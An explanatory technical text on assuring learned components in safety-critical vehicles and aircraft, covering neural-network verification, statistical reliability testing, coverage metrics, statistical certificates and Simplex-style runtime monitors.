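Most networks in this field use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). The function is linear on each side of zero, so the whole network reduces to linear formulas if one knows whether each neuron's input is positive or negative. Verification is difficult because one usually doesn't know this for every neuron.

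Take a lane-keeping controller with a single input x, the car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, with negative values to the left. Two neurons compute how hard to steer back:

h₁ = max(0, x)

h₂ = max(0, −x)

y = h₁ + h₂

The requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5 while x is between −1 and 1.

The quickest method is to calculate the range of possible values at each step of the network, starting from the range of x. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound is above 1.5, so these interval bounds do not prove the requirement. They do not refute it either, because y could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at once. The bounds are too loose because they do not account for both neurons depending on the same x. In a deeper network, the next layer would start from this overly wide range and usually widen it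 further.

Splitting the problem into cases gives an exact answer and shows that the requirement holds. If x is zero or more, then h₁ = x and h₂ = 0, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ = −x, so y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The difficulty is the number of cases, which can double with each added neuron because each neuron can be on or off. Two neurons allow up to four combinations, ten allow up to 1,024, and 300 allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

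A middle way is to bound h₁ and h₂ with sloping lines. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1 without splitting into cases. The best current verifiers carry sloping bounds like these through the network and split a case in two only where the bounds are still too loose.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

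*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gave the field its standard test problem, the neural networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's designers had stored the right advice for each situation in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, they trained 45 small networks that together fit in 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to either side, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score.

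Earlier verifiers for whole networks had coped with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If it is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | Both proved for all 42 networks tested | 11 hours |
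| If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | Timed out |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found in the one network tested | 11 hours |

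Reluplex avoids checking most of the 2³⁰⁰ cases by temporarily allowing violations of the ReLU rule while it searches for a counterexample. It then repairs the violations one at a time, splitting into separate cases only for neurons where they keep recurring. The first property in the table took about 37,000 splits per network.

The counterexample was a real defect. The network disagreed with the original table, as simulations had also suggested, and the team planned to retrain it. Another property failed on 35 networks because the requirement was wrong. It stated that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is far away, but the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, which the team decided was acceptable.

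Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, which means that it is as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that is always fast. The core of the argument fits in one line. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are each 0 or 1, a single ReLU neuron is enough to compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is 1, and 0 otherwise. Combining many such pieces can produce a network that reaches a certain output only if a long list of logical conditions can all be true together. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every such logic puzzle quickly. This is a worst-case result, so it does not rule out fast verification of the networks that engineers build.

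### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verification tools have become much faster. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports how thirteen tools performed on 3,373 problems in the main track, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them (94 per cent), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including those on which Reluplex had run out of time. The winner usually needed less than three seconds.

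The other problems vary widely:

| Network | Number of inputs | What the tools had to prove | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers for standard control tasks | 2 to 6 | The system starts safe and stays safe, for every possible state | 12 of 12 settled, 6 of them proofs |
| Estimator of an aircraft component's remaining life | 400 to 800 | For example, that the estimate stays in the expected range for given sensor readings | 62 of 62 settled, 45 of them proofs |
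| Simplified version of the YOLO object detector | 8,112 | At least one box still identifies the object after small changes to the pixels | 66 of 72 proved |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 2,700 to 12,000 | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 36 of 45 settled, all of them counterexamples |
| VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters | 150,528 | The label survives changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 proved |

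*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) argues for statistical evidence in place of proof, partly on the grounds that proof is intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. The VGG-16 result shows that this is no longer a general limit. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty, which also depends on how large X is and how the network was trained. The winner settled only 38 of 60 problems on a set of much smaller image classifiers, though the set included many deliberately difficult cases. The paper's other objection is more lasting. A verifier needs the network's parameters, so a car maker that buys a sealed detector cannot verify it without the supplier's help.

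Assessors also have to consider whether the verifier is correct. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, but there is no equally simple check on a claim that no counterexample exists. Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties for wrong results or missing counterexamples, though the winner had only one. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, while the next best tool managed 123. ACT may be better at these problems, but they were a weak test for false proofs because their designers had removed images with known counterexamples. Another entrant, SobolBox, reports that a property holds if extensive sampling finds no violation, and its developer describes these answers as unsound. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a manufacturer that submits a verifier's output as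 safety evidence should expect questions about the verifier.

AI now does some of this work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It settled 3,108 problems without a penalty. AI wrote the verifier, which then produced the proofs. In *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026), a coding agent wrote some of the proofs itself, though they concern a conventional program. Lean, a proof-checking system, confirmed every step. Human reviewers still had to check that the theorems stated what they had meant to prove, which for a pedestrian detector is harder than writing the proofs.

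### Small changes to known images

Most proofs about image networks concern local robustness. The network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same label to every image x′ that satisfies

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i

The size of δ strongly affects both whether a network is robust at a given point and how long the proof takes. At one point in the input space of an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found a counterexample for δ = 0.05. At another point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and four hours for δ = 0.1.

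For images, δ is often between one and eight steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. A proof at that level is useful evidence about sensor noise, but it does not cover a pedestrian kneeling down, which changes thousands of pixels by far more than eight steps. It may not cover camera movement either. In one set of competition problems, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves by amounts such as a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of 100 cases. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves about 46 centimetres between frames at 30 frames per second, about 46,000 times that camera movement.

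Local robustness also does not mean that the label is right. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust. The two vision transformers in the competition classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly, so many of their stable answers could be wrong. (The competition chose images for difficulty, so it does not measure how many.)

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but the results so far are modest. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, a network trained to withstand changes of two brightness steps classified 83.5 per cent of test images correctly. α,β-CROWN could prove that changes of that size would not alter the correct answer for 66.0 per cent of test images. For eight steps, the figures for a similar network were 57.2 and 35.5 per cent. These accuracies are too low for a pedestrian detector in a car.

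A stronger property is robustness around every possible input. One can state it by taking two copies of the network and requiring that similar inputs always lead to similar outputs. This doubles the number of neurons and removes the restriction to a small region. Katz and colleagues were able to check it only for small networks.

### Properties that nobody can write down

The emergency brake's designers would like to prove that the network detects a pedestrian in every image that contains one. The required output is easy to specify, but nobody has a formal definition of the input set X, the images that contain a pedestrian. A faster verifier would not help, because it would still need that definition.

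One way round this is to describe the scene instead of the pixels. One of the competition's problem sets concerns a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network, trained to generate such images, feeds its output to the first. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the rest of the scene. A requirement about position and heading is easy to write, and several tools settled all 60 problems.

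The proof then covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces a wet taxiway with the sun straight ahead, the proof leaves out that case, just as a data set without such images would. The team would also have to show that the generated images match what a real camera records at each position, which it can do only by comparing samples. The method is still worthwhile because it allows exact statements about position and heading, but part of the evidence must again come from learning assurance.

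### Rounding in the deployed network

Verifiers generally treat a network as if it calculated with exact numbers, but the computer in the vehicle rounds. In exact arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 equals 1. A computer working in single precision, a common format with about seven significant digits, gets 0 because it cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it down to 16,777,216. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. The result can therefore depend on the number format and the order of operations, and a graphics processor that works on many sums in parallel may not always use the same order.

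Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that a deployed network can behave very differently from the one that was verified. They deliberately built a network that classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly at one numerical precision and 0.11 per cent at another, and none of the verifiers they tested detected the difference. A dishonest supplier could hide such a flaw, but the example does not show that rounding does comparable damage to networks nobody has tampered with.

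*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) examines verifiers that overestimate how sensitive a network is, in order to be fast and safe. Rounding can make one of their certificates false only if the rounding errors are larger than the margin by which the image passed plus the slack from the overestimate, so the danger is mostly for images that pass by a small margin. A team could therefore require a margin greater than any rounding error its hardware can produce.

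A more direct remedy is to verify the network that will run. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) recommended including the details of the deployed arithmetic in the proof, or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers. Szász and colleagues expect that verifiers will need strong assumptions about the hardware, and note that a computer that always performs the same operations in the same order would help greatly. In EASA's W-shaped process, a proof about the trained model in the first V therefore does not automatically apply to the inference model in the second. Even slightly rounding a parameter creates a different network, so the team should repeat the proof on it.

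### Which demands a proof can meet

IEC 61508's informal scale of rigour places formal proof at R3, its highest level. For aviation, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, draw several demands from EASA's 2024 concept paper, including verification against requirements and evidence that the model behaves stably across its whole ODD. A proof can meet some of these completely and is no help with others:

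| Demand | What a proof can supply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The model meets each requirement | A complete answer, if engineers can state the requirement mathematically | Whether the requirement is the right one |
| Small disturbances do not change the result | Local robustness at chosen inputs | Other inputs, and whether the original result was correct |
| Behaviour is stable across the ODD | A complete answer for a few inputs with known ranges | Most of the ODD of a camera |
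| The converted model still meets its requirements | A second proof, about the inference model and its arithmetic | Any difference between the assumed and the actual hardware |
| The ODD is complete and the data represent it | Nothing | Everything |

Controllers with few inputs do much better on this list than networks that process camera images. Dividing the range of each of the five ACAS Xu inputs into ten parts gives 100,000 boxes, and a verifier can check them all. A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 inputs, and halving the range of each would give 2⁷⁸⁶⁴³² boxes. A controller's inputs also have physical meanings, so "directly ahead" can be specified as a range of angles.

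Another advantage of collision avoidance is that a full specification already exists. The table that the networks are meant to replace contains the right advice for every situation it lists, and no such table exists for street scenes. Christensen and colleagues can therefore compare a network with the collision-avoidance table entry by entry and store the correct advice wherever the two disagree.

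Even for a controller, the proof may not cover the outcome that matters. Katz and colleagues proved what the networks advise, but left for later work whether following the advice prevents a collision. Proving that also requires a mathematical model of how the aircraft moves. In one set of competition problems, about keeping a small drone stable, the model of the drone's motion is itself a neural network, trained to approximate the real motion. Two tools settled all 80 of these problems, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. The proofs apply only to the approximation, so somebody still has to show that the real drone behaves closely enough like it.

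The same distinction applies to the emergency brake. If its designers used a learned controller to choose the braking force from distance and speed, they could probably prove that the controller always brakes fully when a detected pedestrian is less than 1.5 seconds away. They could also prove that, on selected images, a little sensor noise does not change the output of the detector that supplies the distance. Most of the evidence that the detector finds pedestrians would have to come from tests.

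## Testing and statistics: how much evidence is enough

Since nobody can prove that the pedestrian detector finds pedestrians, its makers have to run it many times and count the misses. The lower the failure rate they want to claim, the more runs they need, and for very rare failures the number becomes impractical.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant average rate of λ failures per hour. The probability that it runs for n hours without failing is

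e^(−λn)

After n hours without a failure, a tester wants to know how high λ could still be. The usual convention is to rule out any rate at which such a clean run would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. At the limit,

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three: after n failure-free hours, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Turned round, it gives the length of the test:

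| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | One system running non-stop | 1,000 systems running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

The first row is the limit for automated driving that Li Bo gave in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*, and the last is aviation's target for catastrophic failures. A small fleet could test the driving limit over a weekend, but no fleet could test the aviation target before approval.

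These are the shortest tests because they assume no failures. One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so the 30,000 hours become 47,000 and then 63,000. If the developers repair the fault, they have a new system and strictly have to start testing again from zero.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, examined several ways around this problem in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and rejected them all. Their example was a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and even with 10,000 copies on test the first failure would take 114 years to appear.

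One proposed shortcut was to extrapolate from debugging. Each repaired fault makes a program fail less often, so a curve fitted to the improvement might predict when the program will be good enough. In one experiment, a program's failure probability fell from 0.98 per input after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. The fitted curve implied that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the remaining faults so rarely cause failures.

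*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same kind of calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Measuring a similar death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 people would be killed. Accepting 50 per cent confidence, as car makers sometimes do for components, would cut the distance required without a death to about 64 million miles, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would then pass half the time.

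### What simulation, fleets and prior evidence have changed

Simulation removes the shortage of test hours. A simulator running at ten times real speed on 10,000 computers would finish 3 billion hours in under three and a half years. The result applies to real roads only if dangerous situations are as common there as in the simulator and the detector responds the same way to real and simulated images. Both conditions need evidence from real roads. Butler and Finelli found that accelerated testing could support very low failure rates for systems that receive an input only once a day or once a month, because a tester can run through years of such inputs quickly. They had little hope for systems that receive many inputs a second, such as a detector processing camera images.

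Kalra and Paddock's report cited 1.3 million miles driven by Google's test cars. Waymo, which grew out of that project, now reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It calculates that its cars had 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about 3 such crashes against an expected 58. Allowing for chance, the 95 per cent upper bound for 3 events is about 7.8, less than a seventh of the human figure. Waymo's cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, against an expected 93.

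This is strong evidence that the cars cause fewer serious injuries than human drivers do where the cars operate. It does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths, because the category combines deaths with serious injuries. It is also far from aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 11 million hours. Even with no failures, that could support a claim of only one failure in 3.6 million hours. Aviation's figure would require a record about 280 times as long.

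The figures come from the company, but an outside study supports their direction. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the US road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. It counts only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police, and finds that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these than human drivers, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The exception was Austin, where the cars had 4 per cent more crashes, though the sample was small. The study gives no rates for other companies because they must report crashes but not miles. Both sets of results describe whole cars, so they do not give a failure rate for pedestrian detection, and they became available only after the cars were on the road.

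Using prior evidence is the third possible way to reduce the amount of testing. Bayesian statistics can combine the test results with the confidence an assessor has already gained from reviewing the design, the data and the simulations. However, an overly generous starting assumption can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference limits this risk by using only a few statements of belief from the assessor and assuming the least favourable distribution consistent with them.

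Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent confident, before any driving, that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. The least favourable case consistent with that belief is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is exactly a tenth of the human rate and a 10 per cent chance that it is just above the human rate. Each mile without a death makes the second possibility less likely. After about 76 million miles without a death, the assessor can be 95 per cent confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, whereas the rule of three requires 275 million. If the assessor starts only 50 per cent confident, the method requires 300 million miles, so it saves no miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also finds that the approach can make the mileage feasible if confidence is already fairly high.

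Justifying the 90 per cent is the hard part. For a learned component, it would have to rest on the evidence from learning assurance, and no accepted method derives a probability from a well-kept data set. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when the results of successive tests may depend on each other, a long run of successes eventually lowers the assessor's confidence unless it was high enough at the start. In some cases a clean record supports less confidence than one with a few failures, because a very long clean run is also what one would expect from a test that keeps repeating the same easy case.

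### From a hazard rate to a miss rate

A test of the pedestrian detector alone does not have to last for billions of hours, because most hours of driving contain nothing for the brake to do. The safety team can count encounters instead, meaning occasions when somebody is in the car's path. The link between the two is

rate of harm = encounters per hour × probability of a miss × probability that a miss leads to harm

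The team first has to allocate the failure rate, which means dividing the harm it will accept from the whole vehicle among the possible causes. Suppose the vehicle's allowance is one harmful event per million hours, and missed pedestrians get a tenth of it. Suppose also that an encounter occurs once in 100 hours. The rest depends on who else might stop the car:

| | Attentive driver | Driverless car |
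|---|---|---|
| Allowed harm from missed pedestrians | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Encounters | 0.01 per hour | 0.01 per hour |
| Probability that a miss leads to harm | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Allowed probability of a miss | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Encounters without a miss needed to show it | 3,000 | 150,000 |

Testing the hourly rate of harm directly would take 30 million hours, but a team could stage 3,000 encounters on a test track or collect them from recordings within months. The team would also need good estimates of the other two factors. If drivers stop paying attention because the brake works so well, the probability that a miss leads to harm might rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and the same detector would cause ten times as much harm as the team had allowed.

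The next step is from encounters to single images, since developers usually measure a detector image by image. Suppose the detector has ten frames in which to see the pedestrian, one detection is enough to trigger the brake, and the detector misses 5 per cent of pedestrians per frame. If the misses are independent, the probability of missing all ten is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻¹³

or about one in ten trillion. If they are fully correlated, so that a person missed in the first frame is missed in all of them, the probability is 0.05. The first figure is ten billion times better than the requirement for the car with an attentive driver, and the second is fifty times too high, although the score per image is the same.

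Real detectors fall somewhere in between. Suppose 1 per cent of the people in encounters are kneeling or otherwise unusual, and the detector misses them in every frame. It misses everyone else in about 4 per cent of frames, with each miss independent of the others. The average miss rate is still about 5 per cent per frame, but the detector now misses 1 in 100 encounters entirely, and almost all of these involve the unusual people. A team can discover this only by scoring whole encounters.

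Butler and Finelli had criticised the same assumption of independence in software with voting, where separate teams write three versions of a program and the system uses the majority's answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. Without independence, the system's chance of failing in an hour, at one run per second, could be anywhere from zero to about 1 per cent. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli also pointed out that moderate testing cannot establish independence. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a team could test for 100 years, see none, and wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

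*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through an aircraft example, from the safety limit for a whole system to the limit for its machine-learning component. The system uses a camera and a neural network to recognise "No Entry" signs while the aircraft taxis, and warns the pilots before they enter a prohibited area. Because the pilots are also looking for the signs, a missing warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree, a diagram of how smaller failures combine into a larger one, divides this limit among the parts of the system. The network and the logic that processes its output may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations.

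The speed of the aircraft, the pilots' reaction time and the braking distance leave time for 12 images. The system confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails after 7 or more misses. If p is the probability of a miss in one image and the misses are independent, the probability of failure is the sum, from k = 7 to 12, of

C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. This stays within the limit as long as p is below about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, for which the probability of failure is about 5 in 100,000. To check it, Pai allows an error of half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124 and uses Hoeffding's inequality, which gives a minimum of 26,393 independent test images. An unremarkable network that misses one sign in ten per image could therefore be good enough.

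Pai acknowledges that the images in a taxi sequence are not independent, but uses the formula only to set the requirements and says that engineers must verify them with realistic sequences. This is reasonable if the team tests the requirement for whole signs, which by the rule of three takes about 15,000 encounters without a failure. Testing only the requirement per image is not enough. A network that misses one sign in ten, and misses those same signs in every image, has p = 0.1 and satisfies the requirement per image, but its failure rate for whole signs is 500 times the safety limit. Pai also leaves out false alarms, and says that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

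### Why the evidence goes out of date

Like the generalisation bounds, the rule of three assumes that the tests are random draws from the conditions of use, but conditions on the road change. Distribution shift, a change in how often different inputs occur, can raise a frozen model's failure rate. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 standing people and 1 in 5 kneeling people. If 1 person in 1,000 is kneeling, it misses about 12 people in 10,000. In a district full of roadworks, where 1 in 50 is kneeling, it misses about 50 in 10,000.

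Moving to a new city can have the same effect. Waymo's comparison provides little evidence about driving in snow, because the cities it covers have hardly any. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) reports that companies tend to either count all their earlier mileage after such a move or discard it, and proposes a conservative Bayesian method that gives the old mileage a reduced weight. That is more sensible than either extreme, but someone still has to choose the weight without knowing how similar the new city is, which is the reason for testing there.

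Events that are individually rare can also add up to a high failure rate. A car might face 10,000 kinds of strange situation, such as a man in a bear costume or a mattress sliding off a lorry, each once in 100 million hours of driving. If it fails in all of them, it fails once in 10,000 hours overall. Finding and fixing a hundred of them would take about a million hours of driving and lower the failure rate by only 1 per cent. The car could get a perfect score on a test set that contains none of these situations. Engineers can try to cover them with staged or simulated scenes, but to calculate a failure rate from the results, they have to estimate how common each situation is.

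Retraining causes a third problem, because it produces a new model with no operating record. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving non-stop, with a new network every month, collects about 730,000 hours per version. Even with no failures, that supports a claim of no better than one failure in 240,000 hours. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* considers it probably infeasible to carry evidence from one version of a learned component to the next, because nobody can explain what changed inside. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes newer Bayesian methods that carry evidence over by assuming that the new version is an improvement. An engineer can often defend that assumption for a repaired line of code, but it is harder to defend for a retrained network, which may be better on average and still be worse at recognising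 wheelchairs.

Developers can reduce the loss by running the new network on recorded encounters from the old fleet. This works fairly well for a detector, because the pedestrian is in the recording regardless of the network's output. It works less well for the whole car, because a car that braked earlier would have recorded different images from then on. A more cautious policy is to deploy in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* also describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company starts with a small fleet and expands it as safe operation raises the conservative estimate of how long the fleet can operate without a failure. The public still bears the early risk, but fewer people are exposed to it.

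### Neuron coverage as a replacement for code coverage

Statistics measures how often the detector fails, but engineers also want to know whether their tests have left part of it untried. Code coverage is uninformative for a neural network, so in *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. Their tool searched for inputs that both raised neuron coverage and made several networks trained for the same task disagree. It found many errors, but the search for disagreement alone could account for that.

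Later experiments cast doubt on coverage as a measure of test quality. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (Li et al., 2019) found no strong correlation between a test set's coverage and the number of misclassified natural images it contained. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada et al., 2020), tests generated to increase coverage found fewer defects and looked less natural.

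The two-neuron lane-keeping controller suggests why. One test with the car to the right of the centre line activates the first neuron, and one with the car to the left activates the second. These two tests give full coverage without checking the steering at any other distance from the line. Unlike an untested branch of code, an inactive neuron does not correspond to a case that someone considered. A neuron that responds to legs counts as covered after one photograph of a man walking, even if the network fails to detect people who are kneeling. High coverage is therefore not evidence of safety, though low coverage may indicate that the test images are too alike.

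### A proposed statistical certificate

Levy and Perl propose that regulators certify learned components by sampling, without access to their parameters. A public authority would set the acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances the component must withstand, ε. The developer would then use existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The component would pass if the bound were no higher than δ.

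RoMA makes many randomly altered copies of one image, with changes no larger than ε. For each copy, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. If these values follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA uses the curve to calculate how often confidence in a wrong label would exceed a threshold. If they do not, it first tries to transform them to fit. gRoMA repeats this for many images of one category, such as "pedestrian", averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

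Assuming a normal curve lets a small sample support a tiny probability. Suppose that over 1,000 disturbed copies, the confidence in the wrong label averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is then six standard deviations above the average, which a normal curve puts at a probability of about one in a billion. But no copy came close to the threshold, and a test on 1,000 values cannot check the shape of the curve that far out. If extreme values are slightly more common than the curve predicts, the true probability could be thousands of times higher.

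The reported experiments do not test the method at this level. On networks small enough to check exactly, of the size used for aircraft collision avoidance, RoMA's estimates came within 1 per cent of the true values in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. On language models with random typing errors, one estimate was 94.44 per cent, against a true value of 94.61 per cent, even though the values did not follow a normal distribution. These results are good for comparing two networks, but an error of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times a failure probability of one in a billion.

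One in a billion per hour is nevertheless the limit Levy and Perl choose for their example, an emergency brake. They divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They present the example as a proof of concept and give no measurements. They do say that a developer can calculate the necessary sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, and the calculation is discouraging. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence, it gives

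n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

To show that a failure rate is below one in a billion, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 2.3 × 10^18 test images, which would take about 73,000 years to run at a million images a second. For a limit of one in a thousand, the same formula gives 2.3 million images, which a large company could manage. Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative and could keep safe systems from passing. The rule of three would need only 3 billion independent trials with no failures to show a rate below one in a billion at 95 per cent confidence.

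The other main difficulty is that gRoMA uses only images the network already classifies correctly, which a larger sample would not change. If the detector misses the kneeling mechanic in the original photograph, that photograph never enters the calculation. Like local robustness proofs, the certificate therefore covers how stable the correct answers are under random disturbance, not how often the detector finds people. It also excludes deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs.

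The proposal is more useful as a list of decisions for a regulator than as a way to certify a brake. Besides δ and ε, the regulator would have to specify the confidence level, the weights for each kind of disturbance, which updates require a new certificate, and whether δ applies per image, per encounter or per hour. Levy and Perl argue that the acceptable failure rate is a public choice that engineers cannot make alone, and call for open deliberation on it. They report that no major jurisdiction has yet set such a rate for high-risk AI.

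## Monitors and conventional safety functions around a learned component

If testing cannot practically show that a learned component is reliable enough, engineers can design the system to depend less on it. They add a simpler component, developed using the conventional V-model, that can overrule the learned one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the aim as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than making it fully verifiable.

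Engineers call this pattern the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers try new controllers on safety-critical systems and update controllers while a system was running.

### From proposal to fallback

Take a driverless car in which a network chooses the speed and steering, and a conventional emergency brake uses lidar to look for obstacles. The following steps repeat several times a second:

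1. The network proposes an action, such as continuing at 50 kilometres per hour.
2. A monitor checks the proposal against written limits, such as being able to stop before the nearest obstacle.
3. If the proposal is within the limits, the car carries it out.
4. If not, the fallback takes over and brakes the car to a stop.

The monitor has to switch early enough for the fallback to succeed. Braking at 7 m/s², a car at 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, and it travels another 4 metres if the switch takes 0.3 seconds. The monitor must therefore act at least 18 metres before the obstacle. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, lists hand-written rules, a classical controller, a safe stop and a human supervisor as possible fallbacks.

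This arrangement moves the strict integrity requirement to the monitor and the fallback. Suppose the network alone would cause a collision once in 1,000 hours, and the limit is one in 10 million. The monitor and brake may then fail on at most 1 in 10,000 of those occasions:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ collisions per hour

By the rule of three, 3,000 hours without a dangerous action would support the network's figure, and 20 cars could drive those hours in a week. The brake now has the more demanding target, but an assessor can trace its written code to requirements.

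The calculation is valid only if the brake is no more likely to fail when the network fails than at other times. It also covers only the hazards the monitor checks for, and a lidar brake does not check for red lights.

### Watching inputs, outputs and confidence

Many monitors cannot check whether an action is safe, so they look for signs that the network may be wrong. EASA asks for checks on inputs, outputs and confidence in its explainability objectives. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, classify such monitors and apply several of them to a network that finds runways. For a landing aid, the main kinds compare as follows:

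| What the monitor checks | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Input: operating conditions | An approach at the wrong angle | A fogged lens on a correct approach |
| Input: familiarity of the image | Unusual brightness or blur | An unusual runway in an ordinary-looking picture |
| Output | A runway outline that jumps or vanishes between frames | A mistake that stays the same in every frame |
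| Stated confidence | A detection with a low score | A confident mistake, or a runway the network never detected |

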